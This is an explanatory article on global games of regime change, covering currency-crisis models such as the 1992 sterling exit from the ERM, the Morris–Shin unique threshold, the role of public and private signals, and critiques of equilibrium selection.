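# Repeated global games of regime change: what coordination thresholds say about survival and collapse

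## What is a game of regime change, and why can its outcome be open?

A game of regime change is a mathematical model of an existing arrangement that lasts until enough people act against it at once. The arrangement, which economists call the regime or the status quo, may be a fixed exchange rate, a bank or a government. Nobody can bring it down alone, and anyone who acts against it when too few others do ends up worse off than if they had done nothing. Much of the early work was about currency crises, and economists have since used the same mathematics to study bank runs, debt crises and revolutions. In the simplest version of the model, a regime of a given strength may survive or collapse depending only on what people expect each other to do.

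### Sterling in September 1992

In 1992 Britain belonged to the Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM), a system in which European governments kept their currencies within bands against one another. When a currency fell to the floor of its band, its central bank had to buy it with foreign reserves. In *Britain's Last Currency Crisis*, Naef (2022) uses the Bank of England's archives to reconstruct the events of Wednesday 16 September. By 9 in the morning the Bank had spent over £1 billion supporting the pound. The government announced a rise in interest rates to 12 per cent at 11:00 and to 15 per cent at 2:15, but the pound stayed at its floor. At 7:30 that evening the chancellor, Norman Lamont, announced that Britain was leaving the ERM. The Bank had spent $22 billion, in a year when the world's currency markets turned over about $880 billion a day.

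A speculator that morning borrows pounds and sells them for German marks. If the government gives up the peg, the pound falls, and she can buy back the pounds she owes for fewer marks than she received. If the peg holds, she loses the interest and dealing costs. Her sale is tiny next to the Bank's reserves, so her profit depends almost entirely on how many others are selling. Chamley (2012) likens a fixed exchange rate to a stag hunt, the textbook game in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together. The speculators have far more money than the central bank, but only if they act together.

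In a two-trader example from the economist Maurice Obstfeld, a government commits reserves of 10 to its peg, and each trader holds 6 in domestic currency and pays 1 to sell it. If only one trader sells, the reserves cover the 6, the peg holds, and the seller loses 1. If both sell, they demand 12, the reserves run out, and the peg falls. Both then profit, provided the devaluation is worth more than the cost of selling. Each should therefore sell if the other will, and hold if the other will hold. If the reserves were 5, either trader could break the peg alone, and if they were 15, the two together could not.

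### The basic game

The standard model replaces the two traders with a crowd. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) starts from a version with a continuum of people, so many that each is a negligible share of the whole. All choose at the same moment whether to attack or stay out. The share who attack is the attack size, A, which lies between 0 and 1. The regime has a strength, θ, and collapses if A is at least θ. For example, a peg of strength 0.3 falls if at least 30 per cent of speculators sell.

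θ usually reflects someone's decision. In *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, Morris and Shin (1998) give the government a fixed value from keeping the peg and a cost of defending it. The cost rises with the share of speculators who sell and falls as the economy gets stronger. The government abandons the peg once the cost reaches the value, so the critical mass of sellers depends on the state of the economy. The basic game takes that critical mass as given and calls it θ.

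The payoffs are these:

| | Regime collapses (A ≥ θ) | Regime survives (A < θ) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1 − p | −p |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 |

Here p, a number between 0 and 1, is the critical probability. Someone who puts the chance of collapse at q expects q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p from attacking, which simplifies to q − p. She expects to gain by attacking when q is above p and is indifferent when the two are equal. In the currency case, suppose that a devaluation would lower the pound by 10 per cent and that holding the position costs 1 per cent. The net gain is then 9 and the possible loss 1. Dividing both by 10 gives the table's entries with p = 0.1, so any chance of devaluation above one in ten justifies selling. Higher interest rates make it more expensive to owe pounds. If they doubled the speculator's cost, p would rise to 0.2. The British government's actions on the 16th can be read as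 an attempt to raise p in this way.

The chance of collapse rises with the number of attackers, so each person has more reason to attack when others do. Economists call such actions strategic complements. The opposite is true in most competitive settings. For example, a second bakery on a street makes a third less profitable.

Now suppose that θ = 0.5 and that this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If everybody attacks, A is 1, the regime collapses, and each attacker earns 1 − p, while anyone who stayed out would earn nothing. If nobody attacks, A is 0, the regime survives, and a lone attacker would lose p. Both patterns are Nash equilibria, because no one can do better by changing only their own action. An attack by only some of the players is not an equilibrium, because those who stayed out would do better to join if it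 succeeds, and those who joined would do better to stay out if it fails.

The same reasoning holds for every θ above 0 and up to 1. The ranges on either side are dominance regions, where one action is best whatever others do. At θ of 0 or less, the regime falls even if nobody attacks, so everyone should attack. At θ above 1, it survives even if everyone attacks, so everyone should stay out. In the currency case, Morris and Shin call the three ranges unstable, "ripe for attack" and stable. Unlike the regime's attackers at θ above 1, speculators in the stable range could still force a devaluation, but the currency is already so near its natural level that the fall would not cover the cost of selling.

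In the middle range, the model doesn't predict which equilibrium will occur. Both equilibria exist at θ = 0.05 and at θ = 0.95, and both exist whether p is 0.01 or 0.99. A nearly defenceless regime and a nearly impregnable one therefore get the same forecast, that the regime may survive or collapse. A finance minister also can't use the model to work out whether making speculation more expensive would help. Morris and Shin raise this problem in relation to the 1990s proposals to discourage speculation in international finance with a tax. If beliefs determine the outcome and the theory doesn't explain where beliefs come from, any argument for or against such a tax has to come from outside the theory.

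The same table can describe other crises if its labels are changed. In a bank run, the attackers are depositors withdrawing their money, and collapse means the banking system suspends payments. In a debt crisis, they are creditors who refuse to renew their loans, and the borrower goes bankrupt if too many refuse. In a revolution, they are citizens deciding whether to act against a dictator. Angeletos and colleagues list these interpretations and call the model highly stylised. It has no organisers or police, and its attackers never run out of money.

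### Two older accounts of currency crises

Economists had explained crises before anyone wrote the game in this form, and they disagreed about whether the outcome really is open.

The older account explains collapse by fundamentals, the underlying economic conditions that decide whether a government can keep its promise. *A Model of Balance-of-Payments Crises* (Krugman, 1979) describes a government whose reserves dwindle gradually until a sudden attack takes the rest, generally well before they would have run out. *Are Currency Crises Self-Fulfilling?* (Krugman, 1996) restates this account and shows that the suddenness of the attack, which looks like panic, follows from investors' foresight.

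In this restatement, the government covers a deficit by creating money, and the central bank steadily loses reserves as it holds the peg. While people trust the peg, they want to hold an amount L(0) of domestic money. Once the peg ends, the currency will lose value at a rate π, and they will want to hold only a smaller amount, L(π). With the pegged rate set to 1, an attack drains L(0) − L(π) from the reserves at once. Suppose L(0) is 100 and L(π) is 80. An attack would then succeed whenever reserves are below 20, and if we look only at such a moment, there seem to be two equilibria, as in the game above.

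But everybody knows that the reserves will run out. If nobody attacked before they did, the currency would drop abruptly on that day, and anyone who sold the day before would make a certain profit. So people sell the day before, which moves the drop a day earlier. The same argument then applies to the new date, and so on back to the first moment at which an attack can succeed, when reserves stand at 20. If reserves had been falling by 1 a month, the peg collapses twenty months before they would have run out.

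The theory therefore predicts the date of a crisis from the deficit and the reserves. Neumeyer and Goldstein apply a model of this type to the end of the Bretton Woods system of dollar pegs in 1971–73 and find that it accounts for the timing of the crises. The theory does not apply to a peg whose fundamentals are not deteriorating. Krugman reports Obstfeld's argument that it also describes Britain and Italy in 1992 badly. Both governments were weighing the peg against unemployment and interest rates, rather than printing money until their reserves ran out.

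The second account starts from that choice. Obstfeld (1995), in *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features*, which a journal published in 1996, describes a model in which high unemployment can bring on a crisis that expectations help to cause. His earlier *Rational and Self-Fulfilling Balance-of-Payments Crises* had already shown that even a permanently viable peg may break down. Krugman boils the newer models down to a single inequality. Let g be the gap between the pegged rate and the one the government would prefer, and C the cost to its reputation of breaking its word. Keeping the peg hurts by (ag)² when markets trust it. When they expect a devaluation, interest rates go up and it hurts by ((a + b)g)², where a and b measure how much the gap and the expectation each matter. The outcome is open when C lies between the two:

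(ag)² < C < ((a + b)g)²

Suppose a and b are 1 and C is 10. With a gap of 2, the value to compare with C is 4 if the peg is trusted and 16 if it is doubted, so the government keeps a trusted peg and drops a doubted one. With a gap of 1, the values are 1 and 4, both below C, and the government keeps the peg however much it is doubted. With a gap of 4, they are 16 and 64, both above C, and the government drops the peg even if it is trusted. These are the three ranges of the basic game. The theory predicts that a peg is safe from self-fulfilling attack if it is near its natural level or if abandoning it would badly embarrass the government. In the middle range, the theory gives neither a date nor a probability for a collapse.

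Krugman objects that the outcome is open in the newer models because they leave out any predictable worsening over time, an assumption that has little to do with how governments choose. If g grows every year, for example, investors can work backwards as before. A devaluation that is certain next year raises interest rates this year, which may force the government to devalue this year, and so on back to the first date at which an attack could work. He concedes that this does not apply to Obstfeld's own formal model, in which the government responds to past expectations already built into wages, so nobody has reason to look more than one period ahead. He also makes the claim less firmly where the deterioration is possible but not certain. Still, his objection reduces the range of cases in which expectations alone can decide the outcome.

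The 1992 sterling crisis does not settle the argument. Eichengreen and Wyplosz (1993) compared the two accounts when they examined it, and Morris and Shin cite them for the view that the ERM had been ripe for attack for at least two years. Naef finds that the Bank's own dealers described the pound on 8 September as "uncomfortable but not under great pressure", and his index of market pressure shows nothing alarming until the week of the collapse. This calm does not prove that the crisis was self-fulfilling, because Krugman's theory also has quiet markets followed by a sudden rush. Showing that Britain would have stayed in the ERM on 16 September if nobody had attacked would not prove it either, since that is true of both kinds of crisis. To meet Krugman's test for a self-fulfilling crisis, one would have to show that the same attack would have succeeded several months earlier.

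Even the trigger could have worked through expectations, through θ, or through both. On the evening of the 15th, news agencies carried remarks by Helmut Schlesinger, president of the German central bank, suggesting that a broader realignment of currencies would have worked better than the devaluation of the Italian lira two days before. Naef thinks these remarks most likely set off the crisis. They may have shifted expectations by giving every speculator the same cue at the same time, but they also cast doubt on how far Germany would support weaker currencies, which bears directly on θ. Bordo and Schwartz (1996), in *Why Clashes Between Internal and External Stability Goals End in Currency Crises*, reject the view that recent crises were self-fulfilling and blame conflicts between pegs and fundamentals, as in earlier centuries.

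France came under attack in the same month and kept its peg. The Banque de France spent $35 billion between 17 and 25 September, 50% more than Britain had, and bought it all back over the next twenty-three trading days. Naef credits a firmer commitment and more German help. In the game's terms, France had a higher θ. But survival shows only that A was below θ, and a weaker regime facing fewer attackers could also have survived.

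### A little private doubt

The outcome of the basic game is open only because θ is common knowledge, which it never is among real speculators. The usual way to relax this assumption starts with a common prior, a belief about the regime's strength that everyone shares before anything happens. This prior is a bell curve with mean z and precision α, where precision is one over the variance, so a high α means a confident shared belief. Each person then receives a private signal, which equals θ plus a random error and has precision β.

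Even when β is very high and everyone knows θ almost exactly, the game may not have the same two equilibria, because speculators are still unsure of one another's estimates. A speculator whose estimate is 0.50 cannot tell whether her neighbour's is 0.49 or 0.51, or what the neighbour thinks hers is. A few people may also have estimates so low that they would attack whatever the others did, or so high that they would never attack. Everyone else has to consider how these few will act and how others will respond to them.

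A game in which chance picks the payoffs and each player sees them with some noise is called a global game. The name comes from van Damme and Carlsson (1993), who studied games with two players and two actions each in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*. They proved that as the noise vanishes, players who rule out dominated strategies step by step must end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game like the stag hunt, this means each player takes the action that does better against a partner equally likely to take either one. If the regime collapses only when both players attack, an attack alongside such a partner succeeds with probability one half, so attacking is risk-dominant when p is below one half and staying out is risk-dominant when p is above it. The cost of attacking determines the outcome here, although it had no bearing on the outcome under common knowledge.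 Morris and Shin extended the idea to a large crowd of currency speculators and found one critical state of the economy at or below which the peg falls and above which it holds.

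## How do noisy private signals produce a single threshold for collapse?

The few people with extreme estimates of the regime's strength make the same choice whatever others do, and their choices determine everyone else's. People with slightly less extreme estimates can count on those choices and act accordingly, people with more moderate estimates can then count on theirs, and so on. This reasoning starts from both extremes and meets at a single estimate.

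### Reasoning inwards from both ends

In the currency model of Morris and Shin, the state of the economy is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Each speculator observes it with a small independent error, equally likely to take any value between −ε and ε, and chooses whether to sell the currency. The government then sees the true state and the share of speculators who sell, and keeps or abandons the peg.

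Suppose that in the basic game, p = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and people start with no view about θ. Someone with a signal of x then thinks θ is equally likely to be anywhere from x − 0.1 to x + 0.1. If her signal is below 0, she thinks θ is more likely than not to be below 0, where the regime falls even if nobody attacks. That alone puts the chance of collapse above p, so she attacks.

Everyone can work this out and therefore expects people with signals below 0 to attack. If a regime has a strength of 0.08, signals about it range from −0.02 to 0.18, so 10 per cent of the population sees a signal below 0. That is more than the 8 per cent needed to bring the regime down. By the same calculation, every regime with a strength up to 0.083 must fall. A person with a signal below 0.083 therefore puts the chance of collapse above one half and attacks as well. These additional attacks bring down regimes with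 strengths up to 0.153, and the same reasoning then repeats.

A similar chain of reasoning works down from the top. Someone with a signal above 1 thinks the regime could probably survive even if everyone attacked, so she stays out. So at most, everyone with a signal below 1 attacks. If θ is 0.95, they make up three quarters of the population, which is too few to bring the regime down. Every regime stronger than 0.917 is safe for the same reason, so people with signals above 0.917 stay out too.

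| Round | Everyone attacks with a signal below | Everyone stays out with a signal above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.917 |
| 3 | 0.153 | 0.847 |
| 4 | 0.211 | 0.789 |
| 11 | 0.419 | 0.581 |
| 21 | 0.487 | 0.513 |

The gap between the two columns shrinks by a sixth in each round, and both converge to 0.5. Economists call this procedure the iterated elimination of dominated strategies. Each round discards choices that can no longer be best against anything the others might still do. The procedure assumes very little about expectations, because only one pattern of behaviour is left and nobody has to guess which equilibrium the others have in mind.

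The chain works even if nobody has an extreme estimate. When θ is 0.5, all signals lie between 0.4 and 0.6. A person who sees 0.45 knows that no one else's signal is below 0.25. But someone at 0.25 would have to allow for signals as low as 0.05, and someone at 0.05 for signals below 0. With smaller errors, the chain has more links but ends in the same place. If ε is 0.01, it takes about 93 rounds to get as far as the table does in 11. The chain fails to start only when ε is exactly zero, because a person who sees 0.05 then knows that everyone else sees 0.05 too.

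To prove their result, Morris and Shin first suppose that everybody with a signal below some number k sells and nobody else does. If a speculator's signal is exactly k, her expected profit from selling falls steadily from positive to negative as k rises, so it is zero at exactly one value, x*. In any equilibrium, the lowest signal at which some speculators hold back cannot be below x*, because selling isn't profitable there even though everyone with a lower signal sells. By the same argument, the highest signal at which anyone sells cannot be above x*. Both signals must therefore equal x*, so every equilibrium has the same cutoff.

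That proof assumes evenly spread errors. Heinemann and Illing (2000), in *Speculative Attacks*, use iterated elimination to extend the result to a broader class of distributions. They still find one equilibrium when they allow for sunspots, which are public events that have no bearing on the economy but that speculators might treat as a cue to sell. Morris and Shin's survey *Global Games* (2000, final version 2003) sets out the elimination argument for a family of games with two actions.

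### The threshold with normal noise

Most later work uses bell curves instead of evenly spread errors. As before, the common prior about θ has mean z and precision α, and each private signal has precision β. Φ(y) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of y, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, which turns a share back into a position on the curve.

Suppose that people attack when their signal is at or below a cutoff x*. If the regime's strength is θ, the share with such signals is

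A(θ) = Φ(√β(x* − θ))

This share falls as θ rises, while the share needed to topple the regime, θ itself, increases. The two are therefore equal at just one strength, the collapse threshold θ*:

θ* = Φ(√β(x* − θ*))

Regimes at or below θ* fall, and stronger ones survive. The cutoff x* must in turn make sense to the person whose signal equals it. She combines the signal with the common prior, weighting each by its precision, and arrives at a bell curve for θ with mean (βx* + αz)/(α + β) and precision α + β. Since she is on the border between attacking and staying out, the chance she gives to collapse must equal p:

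Φ(√(α + β) · [θ* − (βx* + αz)/(α + β)]) = p

That makes two equations in two unknowns. The condition for θ* gives x* = θ* + Φ⁻¹(θ*)/√β. Putting this into the indifference condition and rearranging leaves one equation in θ*:

√β Φ⁻¹(θ*) − α(θ* − z) = √(α + β) Φ⁻¹(1 − p)

The right-hand side is a fixed number. The left-hand side runs from minus infinity, when θ* is close to 0, to plus infinity, when θ* is close to 1. There is therefore always at least one solution, and there is only one if the left-hand side never falls along the way. Its slope is

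√β / φ(Φ⁻¹(θ*)) − α

where φ is the height of the bell curve. The curve is highest in the middle, at θ* = 0.5, where its height is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. The slope is therefore smallest there, at √(2πβ) − α, and it is never negative as long as

β ≥ α²/(2π)

If β is smaller than this, the left-hand side dips around 0.5 and, for some values of z, crosses the required level three times. The condition is therefore necessary and sufficient to guarantee a single threshold whatever the prior mean. Angeletos and colleagues add that when it holds, iterated elimination also rules out every non-cutoff equilibrium.

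As an example, let p = 0.5, α = 1 and z = 1, so that people initially think the regime is probably strong. The right-hand side is then zero, and we can solve the equation by trial and error. The last column below shows the attack size that the person at the cutoff expects on average.

| Private precision β | Collapse threshold θ* | Cutoff signal x* | Expected attack size at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
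| 1 | 0.22 | −0.57 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When private signals are poor, the shared belief that the regime is strong protects it. A person attacks only if her signal is −0.57 or lower, because she discounts signs of weakness and expects others to do the same. As signals improve, this protection fades and the threshold rises to 0.5, where it stays however precise the signals become. A little common knowledge of θ, by contrast, would have allowed either survival or collapse.

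### Why the person at the cutoff treats every attack size as equally likely

The limit of 0.5 comes from what the person at the cutoff believes about other people. When β is large, she gives the prior almost no weight, and her uncertainty about θ is just uncertainty about the error in her own signal. She doesn't know that error, so she doesn't know what share of the population has a signal below hers, which is the size of the attack.

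The attack A(θ) is no larger than a share s exactly when √β(x* − θ) ≤ Φ⁻¹(s). Given her signal, and leaving the prior aside, √β(x* − θ) follows a standard bell curve, so the chance of this is s. This means she considers her signal equally likely to hold any rank among all the signals. For example, she gives a 10 per cent chance to an attack of at most 10 per cent, and a 70 per cent chance to one of at most 70 per cent.

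The regime falls if the attack reaches θ*, the size that just suffices at the threshold. With every size equally likely, the chance of this is 1 − θ*. She is indifferent when it equals p, which gives

θ* = 1 − p

This is the risk-dominant threshold, the counterpart for a crowd of the two-player rule.

Morris and Shin call these uniform beliefs Laplacian, after the mathematician Laplace, who recommended assigning equal probabilities to unknown events. They point out that people can reach the equilibrium without a long chain of reasoning. A person could estimate θ from her signal, assume that every attack size is equally likely, and choose her best action on that basis. The assumption is wrong for people whose signals are away from the cutoff, but the mistake doesn't change what they do. Someone with a very low signal, for example, should expect a large attack, but she attacks either way.

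In the currency example in which p was 0.1, the threshold is 0.9, so speculators bring down any peg that 90 per cent of them or fewer could break. If the government doubles the cost of speculating, p rises to 0.2 and the threshold falls to 0.8, which saves the pegs that between 80 and 90 per cent of speculators could break. The game with common knowledge could not be used to predict this effect. Being able to compare policies is a large part of the method's appeal, and Anand and König (2026) recommend it for judging liquidity support, disclosure rules and capital surcharges in *Multiple equilibria?*, a guide for economists who work on financial stability.

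With p = 0.5, a regime of strength 0.7 survives even though the attackers would all gain if they attacked together. They know its strength almost exactly, but can't rely on one another to attack.

A small change in a regime's strength can also greatly change how many people attack it. With β = 10,000 in the example above, about 1 per cent of people attack a regime of strength 0.52, and about 96 per cent attack one of strength 0.48. A crisis can therefore start suddenly after a slight change in the fundamentals, even if the mood has not changed.

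### A correction to the currency model

In 1998 Morris and Shin gave a different formula for the limit. Let D be the size of the devaluation that would follow if the peg broke, and t the cost of selling. They reasoned that the speculator at the threshold thinks the peg equally likely to hold or to fall, so that D/2 = t. But it is the attack sizes that are equally likely. If the peg breaks when a share a of speculators sell, the chance of this is 1 − a, and the correct condition is

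(1 − a)D = t

Morris and Shin credit Frank Heinemann with finding the error. The critical probability in this model is t/D, so the corrected condition means that a = 1 − p at the threshold, as in the basic game.

The correction overturns one of the original paper's policy conclusions. The 1998 formula does not contain a, so Morris and Shin inferred that when speculators are well informed, their total wealth has little effect on the chance of a crisis. They concluded that direct controls on capital would also do little. In the corrected condition, wealth matters even when signals are almost perfect. If speculators have twice as much money, half as many of them can break the peg, and pegs that used to be safe will fall.

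Larger reserves help the government for the same reason. In the limit, as Morris and Shin explain, they help entirely by changing what speculators choose, because they lower the threshold below which speculators sell. Nearly everyone sells below that threshold and almost nobody sells above it, so the additional reserves rarely decide the outcome of an attack already under way.

### One threshold in several notations

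Papers scale the payoffs differently, which can make one result look like several. In each case, p is the loss from a failed attack divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from a successful one. Angeletos and colleagues subtract a cost of attacking, c, whether or not the attack succeeds, so their c equals p. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026), which adapts the model to coups, uses a benefit b from a successful attempt and a cost k of a failed one, so p is k/(b + k).

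| Payoff if the regime collapses | Payoff if it survives | Critical probability p | Threshold with precise private signals, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − c | −c | c | 1 − c |
| 1 | −c | c/(1 + c) | 1/(1 + c) |
| b | −1 | 1/(1 + b) | b/(1 + b) |
| b | −k | k/(b + k) | b/(b + k) |

A cost of c = 0.5 therefore gives a threshold of 0.5 in the first row and 0.67 in the second. The results are consistent. The threshold is lower in the first row because an attacker there bears the cost even when the attack succeeds, and so has less to gain.

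### How shared information brings back several equilibria

The common prior can stand for anything that everyone sees and knows everyone else sees, such as a published reserve figure or a speech. A public report about θ that comes out before people act adds its precision to α and moves the prior mean towards the report's estimate.

In the example with α = 1, β = 1 and z = 1, the only threshold was 0.22. Now suppose an official report with a precision of 3 puts the regime's strength at one third. The shared precision rises to 4 and the shared mean falls to 0.5. The condition for a single threshold now requires β to be at least 16/(2π), or about 2.5, but β is only 1. With p still at 0.5, the equation has three solutions, at about 0.03, 0.5 and 0.97. People know more about the regime than before the report, yet almost any regime of intermediate strength may now survive or fall.

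The three solutions differ in what the person at the cutoff expects others to do. In the equilibrium with a threshold of 0.97, her signal is 2.85. Given the report, she attributes most of that signal to error, estimates θ at 0.97, and concludes that nearly everyone else has a lower signal than hers. She therefore expects 96 per cent of people to attack. At the threshold of 0.03, the cutoff signal is −1.85 and she expects only 4 per cent to attack. Because the report gives people a good idea of where other people's signals lie, a shared expectation of attack or of calm can be self-fulfilling. Better private signals would remove this knowledge. Raising β to 3 leaves a single threshold, at 0.5.

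There may still be only one threshold when the condition fails. If the report had kept the shared mean at 1, for example, the only solution would be a threshold of almost zero, because a precise public belief that the regime is strong leaves people with hardly any reason to expect an attack.

β has to keep up with the square of α because of how the prior affects what a person can infer about her rank. When β is much larger than α, the prior shifts her estimate away from her own signal by roughly α/β times the distance between her signal and z. How much she can infer about her rank from this shift depends on the ratio of its size to the spread of other people's signals, which is 1/√β. This ratio is proportional to α/√β, so private signals can be far more precise than public ones without making rank uncertain. If α is 10,000 and β is 1,000,000, private signals are a hundred times as precise,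 but β would have to be about 16 million to guarantee a single threshold.

When people know θ almost exactly, there may be one threshold or several, depending on how they learned it. Hellwig (2002), in *Public information, private information, and the multiplicity of equilibria in coordination games*, lets the noise in public and private signals vanish together. All the equilibria of the common-knowledge game return if the variance of the public signal shrinks faster than the square root of the private variance. With a public signal, people's doubts about one another's beliefs disappear along with the noise. In an earlier version, *Public Information, Private Information and the Multiplicity of Equilibrium*, Hellwig (2000) took this result as a criticism of the 1998 currency paper.

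Even when there is only one threshold, public news affects behavior more than its information about θ alone would justify. In the earlier case with α = β = 1 and z = 1, if public news raised the shared mean by 0.1 and only information about θ mattered, a private signal 0.1 lower would cancel the news for the person at the cutoff. In equilibrium the cutoff falls by 0.18, because she also expects the news to discourage others. Morris and Shin call the ratio between these two effects the publicity multiplier and find that it is largest just before the equilibrium stops being unique.

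For evidence, they cite Michael Chwe's work on television advertising during the Super Bowl, the American football final. Chwe finds that the advertisers who pay extra for a very large simultaneous audience sell goods that people want more when others buy them too. This fits the mechanism, but the evidence is indirect because it concerns consumer purchases rather than regime change.

The role of public information also complicates some advice in the 1998 paper. Morris and Shin argued that a crisis can start even when every speculator knows the economy is sound. Suppose ε is 0.01 and a speculator's signal is 0.5 above the range in which the peg falls even without an attack. She knows that the peg can survive and that everyone else knows it, and this chain of knowledge about what others know holds for 25 layers but fails at the 26th. Morris and Shin recommended prominent public announcements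 to stop such doubts from spreading, and they attributed the success of the $40 billion rescue package for the Mexican peso more to its publicity than to its size.

An announcement that places the economy safely in the stable range should work this way. One that reveals a middling economy may only restore the original game with two equilibria, one of which is an attack. This analysis assumes that people's beliefs don't affect public news, but market prices and government policies do respond to those beliefs.

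### Does the choice of noise decide the answer?

When p is 0.5, the equation for θ* depends on α and β only through the ratio α/√β. The threshold is therefore the same when the prior precision is 1,000 and the private precision is 1,000,000 as when both are 1. With the higher precisions, people know the regime's strength almost perfectly and there is only one equilibrium, but its threshold is about 0.999 if z is −2, 0.78 if z is 0, 0.22 if z is 1, and 0.001 if z is 3. The threshold can be almost anywhere between 0 and 1 depending on the prior, even though people almost ignore it when they estimate θ.

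In *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (2007), Weinstein and Yildiz use a family of this kind to argue that the global-games answer depends on the information structure the modeller happened to choose. Another of their examples adapts the economist Ariel Rubinstein's "e-mail game". Ann and Ben can bring down a regime only if both attack, and p is 0.6, so each should attack only if the other is more than 60 per cent likely to attack. Beforehand, there is an even chance that different payoffs apply, under which attacking is never worthwhile. Ann learns which payoffs apply. If they are the ordinary ones, her computer sends Ben a message, his computer replies, hers replies to that, and so on. Each message has a one-half chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does.

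If Ben receives nothing, he thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the payoffs are different. Ann would then stay out, so he does too. If Ann's computer has sent one message and received no reply, she thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the message was lost. Ben would then have received nothing and stayed out, so she stays out too. The same odds apply at every step, so both stay out however many messages get through.

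In a second version of the story, only the remote possibility changes, so that under the different payoffs attacking is always the better choice. If Ben has received no message, he thinks it two-thirds likely that Ann is attacking, so he attacks. If Ann has had no reply, she thinks it two-thirds likely that Ben is attacking. That is more than 60 per cent, so she attacks, and the chain continues. After twenty messages each, in both versions, Ann and Ben know that the ordinary payoffs apply, know that the other knows this, and so on through many layers. Their answers to questions about the first ten layers would be the same in both versions, but they both attack in the second version and neither attacks in the first.

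Weinstein and Yildiz prove that this holds very generally. An action is rationalizable if it survives the repeated elimination of actions that are never a best reply. Suppose several actions are rationalizable in a situation with finitely many possible beliefs. For each of these actions, there is another situation with almost the same beliefs, to any chosen number of layers, in which only that action is rationalizable. An analyst who can observe only a limited number of layers cannot know which situation is real. A prediction avoids this problem only if it holds for every rationalizable action, and both attacking and staying out are rationalizable in the middle range of the basic game. On this view, the threshold of 1 − p follows from one of many ways of adding doubt.

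One answer depends on how likely the different payoffs were to begin with. In the version where Ann and Ben attack, those payoffs had a prior chance of one half. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris showed that if the ordinary payoffs are nearly certain from the start, there is always an equilibrium in which both almost always stay out, whatever the messages. Morris and Shin report that this result extends to large groups whose members share the same payoffs and choose between two actions, where it applies to the action that is best when every attack size is equally likely. Weinstein and Yildiz accept the result when people really do start from a known common prior, but reply that in many situations they don't, and the prior is then only the modeller's device for describing beliefs people already hold. A currency market with decades of published data comes closer to having a known common prior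 than a first uprising under a secretive government does.

Penta (2013) objects instead to the theorem's assumption that each action could be the best one whatever others do, which Penta considers unnecessarily demanding in many settings. This objection helps little in the game of regime change, because the elimination argument needs dominance regions at both ends. Ruling out those regions would answer the objection but would also remove the single threshold.

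*Common belief foundations of global games*, by Morris, Shin and Yildiz, replies most directly to the objection, which one of the three had helped write. It traces the single outcome to rank beliefs, meaning the probability each person assigns to her own payoff parameter being higher than her opponent's. If there is nearly common certainty about these rank beliefs, only one action is rationalizable. Noise matters only as one way of producing such beliefs. An earlier draft with the same title, by Morris and Shin (2007), already gave conditions for a single outcome that do not refer to the precision of public and private signals.

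The e-mail game fits this account. Wherever the exchange of messages stops, each player thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other has received one message fewer and so is closer to the possibility of different payoffs. The marginal player therefore thinks her partner will attack with probability one-third in the first version and two-thirds in the second. With uniform rank beliefs, that probability would be one half, below the 0.6 needed to attack, and both players would stay out.

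The theorem still holds despite this reply, because people could hold other beliefs about how they rank, and those beliefs would select other outcomes. But the reply replaces an assumption about endless layers of belief with one that is easier to judge in a particular case, namely that a person on the verge of attacking has no idea whether she is more or less pessimistic than everyone else. This is plausible for traders who each do their own research, but less so when an informed government tries to influence what they see. Edmond (2018), in *Non-Laplacian beliefs in a global game with noisy signaling*, adds such a policymaker to a standard global game and finds that people's equilibrium beliefs about one another then depart starkly from the uniform pattern.

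## What happens when market prices or the regime's own actions carry information?

In a real crisis, the precision of private signals is linked to that of shared ones, but the condition for a single threshold compares them as if they could vary separately. Speculators watch prices set by other speculators' trades, and they watch a government that knows more about its own strength than they do. Throughout 2001, for example, Argentina's bank deposits and the peso's forward rate deteriorated steadily, and the press reported this widely before the country devalued and defaulted.

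### Prices that pool private signals

*Crises and Prices* (Angeletos and Werning, 2006), which uses the Argentine case as an illustration, adds a financial market to the basic game. Before people decide whether to attack, they trade an asset that pays θ. The asset's supply varies at random and nobody observes it, so a high price may mean that traders have good news about θ, or only that the asset is scarce.

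A trader with signal x who faces a price P buys (β/γ)(x − P) units, where γ measures her dislike of risk. Across the whole population the signals average out to θ, so total demand is (β/γ)(θ − P). If supply has a standard deviation of s, the market clears at a price equal to θ plus an error with standard deviation γs/β. The price is then a public signal of θ with precision

β²/(γs)²

With better signals, people trade more heavily on them, and random supply moves the price less. Doubling β makes the price four times as precise. But a single threshold requires β to be at least the square of the public precision divided by 2π, so the required β goes up sixteenfold. With γs = 1 and no other shared information, the numbers are:

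| Private precision β | Precision of the price | β needed for a single threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,592 |

Uniqueness is guaranteed only while β is below about 1.8. Here, sufficiently precise private signals eliminate the single threshold that they would produce under a fixed prior. Angeletos and Werning prove that as either source of noise vanishes, both outcomes of the common-knowledge game become possible again for every regime strength between 0 and 1.

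Less noise can make the outcome more erratic even before that point. Suppose p = 0.5 and β = 0.25. Regimes with a strength up to 0.31 fall if random supply pushes the price one standard deviation above θ, and those up to 0.69 fall if it pushes the price one standard deviation below. With β at 1, the two thresholds are 0.16 and 0.84, although there is still only one equilibrium. Random supply therefore determines whether a wider range of regimes fall when people are better informed.

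The result depends on how the market pools information. Uniqueness fails in the limit only if public precision grows faster than the square root of private precision. If the asset's payoff is only loosely related to θ, the price stays noisy however precise the private signals are, and there is again a single threshold in the limit. Angeletos and Werning also analyse this case and find that more precise private signals still favour multiple equilibria over some range.

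They also consider an asset whose payoff falls as the attack grows, as stock returns might in a crisis. A high price then discourages people from attacking, the smaller attack raises the payoff, and demand for the asset can increase with its price. Several prices may therefore clear the market. Once people see the price, each has only one best action, but nothing determines which price will emerge.

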